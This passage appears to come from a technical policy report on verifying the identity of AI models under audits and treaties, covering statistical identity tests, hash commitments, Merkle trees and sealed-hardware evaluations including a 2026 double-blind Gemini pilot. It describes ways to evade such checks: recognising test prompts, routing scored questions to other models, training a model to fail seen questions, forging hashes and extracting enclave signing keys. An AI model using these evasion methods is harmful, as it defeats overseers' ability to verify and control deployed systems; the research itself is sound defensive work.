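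The methods above look for existing differences between models, whereas Zhang and colleagues have an auditor add one beforehand. The added difference appears in the short reasoning summaries that some services show alongside an answer. The auditor gets trusted access to each model the provider intends to offer and uses a secret key to choose about 30% of that model's vocabulary. It then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries.

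To check a service later, the auditor needs only the summary, the claimed name and the key. It counts the listed words and compares the count with its earlier measurement for that model. As a rough illustration, an unmarked summary of 100 words would contain about 30 listed words, give or take five, so 45 would be strong evidence that the add-on was present.

The researchers tested four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics questions, 97.5% on general questions and all of them on coding questions. For the pair of models that was hardest to tell apart, it detected 87.4%. It detected most quantized copies of three of the models, but only 11% of the 8-bit copies of the smallest model on mathematics and 4% on coding.

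A provider who tampers with the summaries can weaken detection more. Shuffling or deleting words made almost no difference, but translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. When the researchers trained a substitute to imitate the claimed model's summaries, the auditor accepted 63% of the forgeries in the worst case.

The method also checks only the summary, so it can pass when a substitute model writes the answer. A state would have the resources to run both models. It would also have to let an auditor trusted by both sides work with its model before the inspections. The rest of this research does without such access because providers rarely grant it.

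### Honest changes that look like substitution

An equality test checks whether a service behaves exactly like the reference, so it can flag an honest provider for a change that the agreement permits. *CertClaim* examined this problem with coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code on a developer's behalf. It ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations and applied six published tests. Every test flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. When the provider turned off the model's extended reasoning, the MMD and rank tests flagged it every time.

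When *CertClaim*'s developers compared its evidence from the agents' behaviour only with the default settings, the average false-alarm rate on open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the amount of testing quadrupled. The rate rose because permitted changes to the settings do alter behaviour, and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect. A margin wide enough to pass every permitted configuration caught only 26.3% of substitutes, because some permitted changes alter behaviour more than quantization or light fine-tuning does.

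One method makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor runs the claimed model in each of six to nine configurations and records how it behaves. It then gathers evidence from the service, including how the agent works through a task, how much text it produces and how its tokens rank under the claimed model. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. Comparing each configuration with all the evidence prevents a provider from passing one check because its service resembles the first configuration and another because it resembles the second.

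The developers compared this with existing methods across 18 combinations of model, software and task. The figures are AUCs, averaged over the combinations in which each kind of substitute occurred, and the honest services include those that had made permitted changes:

| Method | Other family | Same developer | Fine-tuned copy | Quantized copy | Merged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.844 | 0.745 | 0.630 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
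| Rank test | 0.588 | 0.713 | 0.549 | 0.447 | 0.433 |
| LLMmap | 0.877 | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.581 | 0.728 |
| *CertClaim* | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.877 |

Permitted changes account for much of the weakness of the MMD and rank tests. When every honest service used its default settings, the rank test had an AUC of 0.966 and the MMD test 0.898. LLMmap reached only 0.684 under the same conditions, so permitted changes do not explain its low scores. *CertClaim* had an overall AUC of 0.992 and caught 97% of substitutes at a 1% false-alarm rate. These measurements come from *CertClaim*'s developers, who wrote their own version of the rank test. Nobody else appears to have repeated them yet.

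The parties to an agreement between states should list the permitted configurations before the first inspection, because otherwise an honest state could fail an accurate test. But the auditor must also run the genuine model in every listed configuration, which again requires a trusted copy.

### Recognising the test questions

A dishonest provider can defeat any of these comparisons by identifying the verifier's questions and answering them with the genuine model. Well-known benchmark questions are easy to recognise, and so are unusual ones. Zhu and colleagues consider the MMD test vulnerable because it asks for ten continuations of the same encyclopedia extract, a request few ordinary users would make.

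The usual defence is to make the questions look ordinary and never repeat them. The rank test needs only one answer per question and works with prompts taken from real chatbot conversations. *CertClaim* puts the test inside normal coding work. To measure how well this hides the test, *CertClaim* trained a simple program to recognise audit sessions, with ten leaked ones as examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the program recognised at least 99.6% of the sessions built from artificial tasks. When the tasks were real problems from the same software projects that other users were working on, it recognised at most 1.1%, about the same as guessing. Even 300 leaked sessions barely improved its overall ability to tell these audits from ordinary sessions.

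Hiding only part of the test is not enough to detect the closest copies reliably. *CertClaim* also sends separate questions outside the coding sessions, and these reveal such copies. When the simulated provider answered half of these questions with the genuine model, detection of a 4-bit copy fell to 15%. Larger differences still showed up in the coding sessions, so this tactic helped the provider only if its substitute behaved much like the original.

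Ordinary traffic is harder to imitate when the user is a government. A company's auditor knows roughly what customers ask, but an inspector does not know what a rival's cyber command asks its model, and the rival would not tell her. Questions about a dangerous ability also stand out by their subject. An inspector can mix them with ordinary questions, but a router could send only the dangerous ones to a weaker model and leave the ordinary answers genuine. An identity test on the ordinary questions would then pass, even though the weaker model had answered the questions that determine the result. To avoid this, she has to test identity on the scored questions, where the tested party has the strongest reason to cheat and the best chance of recognising the test.

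### Mixing in substitutes sparingly

A provider need not replace every answer. If a share $q$ of the answers comes from a substitute model $R$ and the rest from the genuine model $P$, the service's distribution is $(1-q)P+qR$. The MMD is a squared distance between average features of the answers, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k\big(P,(1-q)P+qR\big)=q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}_k(P,R).$$

If the provider replaces a fifth of the answers, the signal falls to one twenty-fifth of its full size. Random variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so a verifier would need about 25 times as many to recover the same detection rate. If the provider replaced one answer in a hundred, the verifier would need about 10,000 times as many, which is about 2.5 million answers given Gao and colleagues' starting point of 250.

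Better tests reduce the difficulty of detecting mixed answers but do not remove it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the rank test performed better than MMD on mixed answers. *CertClaim* caught between 88% and 100% of services that used a substitute model for half of their traffic, depending on the model, and between 71% and 100% of those that did so for a quarter. With four times as much testing, it caught all the services that substituted half and between 87% and 100% of those that substituted a quarter.

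A commercial provider that uses a cheaper model for one answer in a hundred cuts its costs by at most 1%, so customers can reasonably ignore very small shares of substitution. A state's gain is not limited in this way. It could use an approved model for routine office work and a forbidden one for a few operations a year, and those few would be the whole purpose of the deception. They would also not be spread randomly through the traffic, so an inspector would be less likely to sample them by chance.

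### Withdrawing access to detail

The strongest comparisons depend on data that the party being tested supplies. Commercial services often return log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, or none, and a provider can stop offering them at any time. The verifier then has to compare text outputs, which are much less useful for detecting quantized and lightly fine-tuned copies.

An agreement can specify in advance what the tested party must return, such as log probabilities, so that a refusal is itself a breach. This is easier for states than for customers, who have to accept a provider's terms. It does not guarantee that the log probabilities are genuine, because the tested party's own software computes them. A state could write an answer with one model and calculate the answer's log probabilities with another. Comparing these log probabilities with a reference model would show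 that they came from the claimed model, but the evaluator would still have to check by other means that this model also wrote the text.

### Why statistics cannot rule out a switch

Suppose the service runs the claimed model throughout the audit and replaces it an hour later. Every answer the verifier collected came from the right model, so the difference on the test questions is zero. By the limit Su and colleagues proved, a test can then flag the dishonest service no more often than it falsely flags an honest one.

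Unannounced tests at unpredictable times make switching harder, since the provider must keep the genuine model ready and recognise each test as it arrives. If a dishonest provider uses a substitute 10% of the time and an inspector tests it at 20 random moments, the chance that at least one test reaches the substitute is about 88%. This assumes that the provider cannot tell when she is testing, because otherwise it could use the genuine model for every test and the chance would be zero.

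*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching models during an audit, and proposes attaching to each response a zero-knowledge proof that ties it to a committed model. Without such proofs, a verifier has to rely on the tested party being unable to recognise her questions, and nobody has measured whether a government could recognise them.

### Comparing without a reference model

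A rival state would normally refuse to give the verifier its weights, which rules out most of the methods. She cannot calculate ranks or log probabilities for a model she does not have, and she cannot train a classifier on labelled answers from it unless she already trusts their source. For closed commercial models, *CertClaim* uses the developer's own service as the reference, but between rivals that service is itself under suspicion.

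The verifier can still compare the instance she tested with the instance in use. The MMD test suits this because it needs only answers from the two sources, not the weights of either model. Gao and colleagues suggest using it to find out whether a service has changed since an earlier date. The verifier would save the answers she collected during the evaluation, put the same questions to the deployed model later, and use the permutation test to judge the difference. She may lose some detection power because, without a reference model to supply extra answers, she can't measure normal variation separately.

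The comparison leaves open several questions that a reference model would settle. If the state uses the small model for both the evaluation and the instance it lets the evaluator reach, the answers will match and the evaluator won't detect the large model. Even a match with the genuine deployed model doesn't show that the model came from the declared training run. Establishing that requires separate tests of whether one model descends from another.

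Reusing questions creates a further weakness, because the tested party saw them during the evaluation and can keep the evaluated model available to answer them. New questions avoid this, but the verifier then also needs the evaluated model's answers to them. Somebody must have kept that model in a form that can still be run, without letting the tested party replace it. If the tested party keeps it, the verifier is again relying on that party's honesty.

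She also needs a way to reach the deployed model. A government could give her a connection to a public service, but an agency would have good reason to refuse access to a system that handles secret work. If the agency provided a separate connection for inspectors, she could not be sure that it led to the deployed model.

A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, since a permitted change, such as a new system prompt or content filter, could cause it. *CertClaim*'s remedy would require running the evaluated model in every permitted configuration, which only the tested state could do. The verifier could ask the state to reproduce the difference under supervision by changing one permitted setting at a time. If no permitted setting accounted for the difference, the state would have to explain it or accept a new evaluation.

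## Committing to the weights with cryptographic hashes

With a cryptographic hash, the tested party can keep the evaluated model itself and the verifier can still detect a replacement.

### Hash functions and salts

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the file holds one word or a trillion weights. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same value.

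A changed file gives a different value. Two files could in principle share a value, because there are more possible files than values, but the best known general method of finding such a pair for SHA-256 takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is beyond any state's computers. Nobody knows a way to recover a file from its 32-byte value except to guess the file, hash the guess and compare.

Guessing works if there are few candidates. Suppose a state publishes the hash of a system prompt, and a rival's intelligence service has narrowed the prompt down to a thousand versions. The rival can hash all thousand and see which one matches. To prevent this, the tested party adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret, and publishes

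$$c = H(s \,\|\, F),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $s$ the salt, $F$ the file, and $\|$ means joining the two end to end. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to guess the salt as well as the file. The value $c$ is a commitment. To open it, the tested party reveals $s$ and $F$, and the verifier recomputes $c$.

Cryptographers require a commitment to be both binding and hiding, as defined in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026). A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different files, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the file. In the scheme above, the hash function makes the commitment binding and the salt makes it hiding.

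Two commitments to the same file look unrelated if their salts differ, so a verifier cannot tell whether two agencies run the same model by comparing the published values. To make that comparison possible, the agreement must require both agencies to use the same salt, or the person or device making the comparison must receive both salts.

### Committing before the test is chosen

The order of events matters as much as the mathematics:

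1. The tested party commits to the model and gives the verifier the value.
2. The verifier chooses the test questions.
3. The tested party opens the file, or loads it and answers the questions with it.
4. The verifier, or a device she trusts, hashes that file with the salt and compares the result with the commitment.

In the simplest version, the tested party hands over the weights in step 3, which a state would refuse to do. The tested party could keep the weights secret if an enclave computed the hash of the weights it was running, or if a zero-knowledge proof showed that the committed weights produced the answers.

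Luck and colleagues show how a company can cheat an audit if it sees the test cases before it commits to a model. They imagine an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. Its model is a decision tree, which reaches each answer through a series of simple comparisons. After the auditor sends the test cases, the company trains the tree on those cases with the correct answers and on slightly altered copies of each one labelled "deny". The finished tree answers every test case correctly and denies almost all other claims.

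In one experiment with this kind of attack, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's data and under 30% on new cases from the same source. Most of the experiments used small models and tables of personal data, so the figures don't carry over to language models. However, preliminary trials suggest the attack also works on neural networks.

A hash comparison would not expose this fraud, because the company deploys the same file that the auditor tested. A state under a treaty would instead want a low score. It could train its strong model to fail the questions it had seen, commit to the resulting weights, and keep using that model with its other abilities intact.

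A state that commits first cannot fit its model to questions it has not seen. Luck and colleagues calculate how much the verifier can then conclude. Suppose the agreement allows an error rate of $t$, and she passes any model whose measured error on $n$ fresh questions is at most $t+\delta$. The probability that she passes a model whose true error exceeds $t+2\delta$ is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2},$$

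and the same limit applies to the probability that she fails a model whose true error is within $t$. With 10,000 questions and a $\delta$ of two percentage points, each probability is below 0.1%. Tests of dangerous abilities are usually much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack had ten attempts per checkpoint, and with ten attempts the limit is about 90% even if $\delta$ is 20 points, which is almost no assurance.

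The verifier also needs new questions for each new commitment. The attack still worked when the company knew only a small part of the auditor's data. Luck and colleagues found that six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to it. Several of these schemes did not specify when the auditor reveals the data, or allowed public data sets.

The verifier can also commit to her questions with a hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that lets parties run a model on each other's secrets and hashes each party's input separately before the computation starts. If an inspector gave the state a salted hash of her questions before it committed to the weights, she could later prove that she had not written them to suit the model.

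### Checking part of a file with a Merkle tree

To check an ordinary hash, the verifier has to process the whole file. A Merkle tree lets her check one piece of it. The tested party splits the file into chunks and hashes each one; these hashes are the leaves of the tree. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With four chunks, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the steps are

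$$h_{12}=H(h_1\|h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\|h_4),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{12}\|h_{34}).$$

The tested party commits to the root. To prove later that chunk 3 belongs to the file, it supplies that chunk, $h_4$, and $h_{12}$, but not the other three chunks. The verifier hashes the chunk to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks that the result matches the root.

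A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2 TB. Split into chunks of one mebibyte (1,048,576 bytes), it has about 1.9 million leaves. Each level of pairing halves the number of hashes, so the tree needs 21 levels, since 20 would cover only about 1.05 million leaves. Proving that a chunk belongs to the tree takes one 32-byte hash per level, or 672 bytes in total.

The verifier can therefore check a random sample of chunks. If 1% of a replacement file's chunks differ from the committed ones, a sample of 300 will include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. She reads about 315 MB instead of 2 TB. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so a few chunks would usually expose it. A sample of 300 would miss a change confined to a single chunk more than 99.9% of the time, and only checking the whole file would reliably find it.

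Each opened chunk also exposes about half a million weights, so opening 300 chunks reveals about 0.016% of the model. A state may or may not accept that exposure. The state would need to salt every chunk separately, because the proof for one chunk includes the hash of its neighbour.

The tree should also fix the order of the chunks. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, does this by hashing each chunk with its position number. For chunks $X_0$ to $X_{n-1}$, the leaves are $H(0\|X_0)$, $H(1\|X_1)$ and so on, so the provider cannot pass off chunk 5 as chunk 9. OVIG publishes the roots for the starting model and the data on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and stores the files elsewhere.

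Hashing the whole file is practical as well. At one gigabyte per second, 2 TB takes about 33 minutes, and several processors can hash separate chunks at the same time. *Sentry* (2025) describes software that hashes a model on the graphics processors where it is already loaded. Developers with many versions of a model can save more work by using a Merkle tree, which lets them check shared parts once and reuse the result (*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

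### What else the tested party must commit to

The weights determine the model's behaviour only in combination with other things, and a dishonest party could change any of these while the hash of the weights stayed the same:

| Item | How a change could mislead the verifier |
|---|---|
| Architecture (how the program combines the weights) | Skipping some layers weakens the model |
| Inference code | The code can send certain prompts to another model |
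| Tokenizer (the software that converts text into tokens) | A scrambled vocabulary makes a capable model write nonsense |
| Precision | The program can round the weights after loading them |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) | An adapter can add or suppress an ability |
| System prompt | An instruction can tell the model to refuse or to answer badly |

The list should also include the sampling settings, which the hashes in Su and colleagues' experiment left out.

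*TAO* (2025), a system for checking computations on neural networks, builds one Merkle tree for the weights and another for the sequence of operations the program performs. Each leaf in the first tree covers a block of weights along with its number format and dimensions, because the same bytes represent different numbers in different formats. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the base model and its adapter together. A separate signed statement links the output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt.

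Separate hashes show which item changed. A state that rewrites its system prompt can publish a new commitment for the prompt alone, and the verifier can see that the weights are unchanged.

The parties also have to agree on how to arrange the data before hashing it. Saving identical weights in a different order changes the hash, so an honest state could otherwise fail the check. *TAO* sorts the blocks by name. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying the owners of training data, rounds each weight to eight decimal places so that tiny calculation differences do not alter the commitment. The verifier then can't detect changes that rounding removes.

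### Signed model files and version names

Developers already hash model files, mainly to protect customers from tampering. They sign the hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The developer lists the hash of every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list. A customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. NVIDIA says it signs each version of its models this way, and OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing sites have adopted the format.

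These signatures protect against an outsider who alters the file between the developer and the customer. In a treaty inspection, the suspect is the state that signs, and it can put a valid signature on a weak model. The published format also lists unsalted hashes. These are harmless when the files are public, but a rival could use them to test guesses about the contents of a secret configuration file.

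The hosting company Replicate uses identifiers made from hashes. Such an identifier is better evidence than a version name chosen by the provider, at least for customers who hold the file, because they can recompute the hash. Customers who only send prompts over the internet can't do this because they don't have the file.

Sharif notes in a draft proposal for an internet standard that signing covers stored files but not the text a model produces, and that no working service ties each output to a particular version. *Beyond Training* (2026) also found no vendor that sells certificates that do this. The closest products, from Anthropic and Google, sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning.

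### The limits of hashes

Any change to the weights, however harmless, produces a completely different hash. Correcting one weight in a trillion changes the hash as much as substituting an unrelated model would, and so does a single faulty bit among the 16 trillion in a 2 TB file. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that inspectors can't tell from a failed hash check whether the cause was cheating or a stray bit. A Merkle tree helps somewhat, because the parties can compare the old and new trees from the root downwards to find the chunks that differ. One damaged chunk would look very different from a retrained model. They still can't tell from the hashes how much a change affects the model's abilities.

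Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to make related checkpoints easier to link. They multiply each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, then hash the smaller matrix $\theta Q$. This is quick enough to do after every training step. A change $\Delta$ to the weights goes undetected only if $\Delta Q = 0$, and they prove that such a change almost certainly has to alter more than a few weights. If $\theta$ has 4,096 columns and $Q$ has 41, for example, a cheater would have to alter at least 42 weights in any row they changed. The published hash by itself shows only whether there is a match. To measure the distance between two checkpoints, the verifier would need the smaller matrices, which contain some information about the weights.

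Two different files can also compute the same function. The order of units within most neural network layers does not matter. If a developer reorders the units and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the model gives the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, but its hash changes. A list of forbidden hashes would therefore be easier to evade than a list of approved hashes, because a model disguised this way would not be on either list.

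A state could also store the approved model on a disk, use that copy to compute hashes and answer every request for a chunk, and run another model on its chips. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing hashes of the weights and inference code between training, evaluation and deployment. They note that the comparison doesn't strictly require sealed hardware but is easier to fake without it, since an ordinary computer can report whatever hash its owner wants.

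Finally, a commitment does not show that the committed model is the developer's strongest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops a way to check a model's answers against committed weights, but it assumes that the commitment is to the right weights, which is the point in dispute in a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats declared and undeclared uses of computing power as separate problems, and a commitment helps only with declared uses.

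### Committing every checkpoint during training

A state would find it harder to choose a weak model for inspection if it had to commit to its models as it trained them. Cankaya includes this requirement among the rules that rival states might adopt. Developers would hash every checkpoint, the training data used between checkpoints, and the scaffolds and anything else used to run the model or draw out its abilities. They would send only the hashes to at least one independent body.

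The body would then hold a dated list of commitments. A state that wanted to present a weak model as its March checkpoint would need to have committed to the model in March, possibly before knowing what the inspectors would look for. The inspectors, not the state, could also choose which checkpoint to open. Under Cankaya's scheme, a state that cannot produce a file matching the commitment fails outright. The state would therefore have to keep the files, and a thousand checkpoints of 2 TB each take up 2 PB.

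The body also has to stop the state from adding or removing entries later. Liu and Sharma link the records in a chain for this purpose. In simplified form, each entry is

$$e_i = H(e_{i-1}\,\|\,c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the new commitment and $e_{i-1}$ the previous entry. Anyone who holds the latest entry can detect a change to any earlier one. Their full system, which also repeats some training steps as a check, increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with two billion parameters. They designed it to make published research easier to trust, and the practical version relies on disguised software that the trainer supposedly cannot copy or alter. A government's engineers might well manage to do so.

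The chain contains only what the state chooses to enter. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes having the chips make the records instead. At random moments, each chip would pause, hash the portion of the weights in its memory, sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The chip could not continue until the server acknowledged receipt. If the moments were predictable, the state could load false weights just before each recording.

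Inspectors could later demand the weights that produced any of these hashes. Shavit expects that a well-equipped state could defeat a chip's built-in protections if it had physical access to the chip, so the plan also requires inspectors to examine a random sample of chips for tampering. The plan covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

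## Running the evaluation inside sealed hardware

The verifier cannot rely on a hash that the tested party's own computer reports. One alternative is to compute the hash in an enclave, a protected area of a chip whose contents stay secret even from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement of which program the enclave is running. If that program hashes the weights it loads and then runs the test on them, the verifier has reason to believe the hash without ever seeing the weights.

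### What the chip signs and what the verifier checks

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways such a company could cheat. It could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return false results. The second is a more general form of the substitution problem.

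The protection relies on secret numbers that the maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Intel and AMD sell processors that work this way, and NVIDIA sells graphics processors that can join the protected area.

An evaluation then goes roughly as follows:

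1. One party starts the enclave. The chip creates a fresh key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so anyone who reads the memory from outside gets scrambled data.
2. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The enclave generates a new pair of keys for receiving secrets and keeps the private one to itself.
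4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the new public key and a random number that the verifier has just sent. This report is the attestation.
5. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the maker's certificate, that the random number is hers (which rules out an old report), and that the hashes match the software she expects. The tested party makes the same checks for itself.
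6. The tested party encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and the verifier does the same with her questions.
7. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the result. When it shuts down, the memory key disappears.

The hashes in step 2 can build up into a single value, called the measurement. In simplified form, with $L_i$ the $i$-th layer of software,

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}\,\|\,H(L_i)).$$

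A change to any layer changes the final value $m$, but the verifier can interpret $m$ only if she knows which software produces it. Developers can publish the source code and arrange the build so that everyone who compiles it gets an identical file and the same measurement. The verifier can then compile it herself or rely on someone she trusts.

The verifier can't do this for the lowest layer of firmware, which the chip maker keeps secret. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator cannot alter it to deceive one of them. She can also refuse any chip whose firmware is older than a version she chooses.

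### Where the hash of the weights enters

The start-up measurement covers software. The weights arrive later, as encrypted data, so the first report gives the verifier no information about which model the enclave will run. The program inside has to hash the weights after decrypting them, and the chip has to sign a second report that includes the hash. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, build their system around such a report. Leaving out some details, it is

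$$A=\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(m,\;H(W),\;H(T),\;R\big),$$

where $k$ is the chip's signing key, $W$ the weights, $T$ the test code and questions, and $R$ the result. If the tested party committed to its model earlier with a salted hash, it can send the salt along with the weights, and the program can compute the salted value instead.

If the chip is sound, $A$ establishes the scoring link by proving that a program with measurement $m$ loaded weights with hash $H(W)$, ran this test on them and got this result. To establish the training and deployment links, the verifier has to compare $H(W)$ with commitments from the training run and with evidence from the deployed system.

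### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed three programs that run in separate enclaves. The first, which is optional, quantizes the developer's full model and publishes a signed record containing the hashes of both versions. The second runs the audit and publishes the record $A$.

The third serves the model to users. It fetches the audit record, loads the developer's model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This would catch a developer who audited one model and loaded another into that enclave, but it can't check a model that the developer runs somewhere else.

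The audit enclave also publishes a record when it starts, before it receives the model. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, so without these records a state could stop any audit that was going badly and repeat it until it got the score it wanted. With a complete public log, the verifier would see which audits started but produced no result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. This type of enclave couldn't use a graphics processor, so the researchers used an ordinary processor and stored the weights at 4 bits. They sent 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered exam questions, summarising, and resistance to toxic requests. The comparison runs used the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a graphics processor with the weights at 16 bits:

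| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it doubled the cost because it required a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio fits the run without an enclave. By the figures in their table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from using an ordinary processor. They expect a version on enclave-capable graphics processors, which they have not built, to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected inference.

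The preparation step lets a developer audit the quantized copy and deploy the full model, using the copy's score as an approximation. In the prototype, the full-precision model scored 7.5 points higher on the exam questions, which the researchers attribute to its precision and to a longer limit on text length. This is a problem for a treaty that caps a dangerous ability, because the treaty would rely on a test of the weaker version.

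### The 2026 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) had used similar software, but with GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology data set, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

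The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran tests with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran tests with its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail but give no scores.

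PySyft, the software that coordinated the work, comes from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for computing on other people's private data. Under its procedure, one party starts the enclave but gains no special power over it except to switch it off. Each party checks the attestation, then uploads its code and secret files and reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The parties agree beforehand who receives the result.

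In the AVERI test, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, on an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Google sent the weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

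Code review is awkward when the code is a trade secret. OpenMined's approach lets a party black out parts of its code. The enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two blocks of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data out. AVERI could then be confident that Google's hidden code wasn't leaking AVERI's questions.

Google could not fully meet this condition. Its software for running Gemini uses proprietary functions, and the project team judged that replacing them would be too much work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

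Trask and colleagues state two further limits. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build because each one uses Google's private signing keys. The project also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

Google was therefore the tested party, the operator of the computers and part of the checking process. An enclave's guarantee normally depends on the operator and the chip maker not colluding. In the pilot, a dishonest Google might have been able to mislead AVERI without help from Intel or NVIDIA. Google had little reason to try, but a treaty could not use the same arrangement.

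### Whether the pilot established which model it tested

The pilot was meant to keep the test questions secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present it as a defence against contamination, in which a model does well because it saw the questions during training. Trask and colleagues do not describe a hash of the weights in the signed record or a comparison with the model that Google's customers use. AVERI had evidence about much of the software that produced the answers, but for the weights it had only Google's statement that they were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

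The list of permitted functions would not have settled this either, even if Google had kept to it. Those functions can't send data out, but they can still weaken a model. For example, hidden code could multiply one layer's output by zero using only ordinary arithmetic. This is one reason a state's commitment should cover the inference code as well as the weights.

With little extra effort, AVERI could have sent a few hundred ordinary, non-secret prompts to both the enclave and Google's public service and compared the answers with the MMD test. A match would have been some evidence that customers get the tested model, although a mismatch could have had an innocent cause.

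Government evaluators are interested in the approach. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The agreement's stated aim is also to keep the data, model or benchmark secret where necessary. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does. Checking the model's identity would add more code to review.

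### Physical attacks and the maker's keys

All of this depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key from one genuine chip could sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist, and the report would pass all the verifier's checks. A state with such a key could run any model on an ordinary computer and copy the approved hash into the record.

In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can extract the key. In October one group published TEE.fail, an attack in which a home-made device costing under $1,000 sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers recovered signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors and found that AMD's were vulnerable too. With forged processor reports, they could also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors. Two related attacks,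 Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier and targeted an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for cloud computing, where the operator guards the building and would lose its customers if it attacked them. But a state that hosts an inspection in its own data centre controls the building and has skilled engineers and a strong motive to attack the machine.

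Chip makers have fixed some weaknesses. BadRAM, which Schnabl and colleagues mention, made AMD processors use the same memory under two addresses, which let attackers pass off an altered enclave as genuine. AMD released firmware updates to block it. Requiring the new firmware protects a verifier against BadRAM, but not against an attack that works on fully updated machines.

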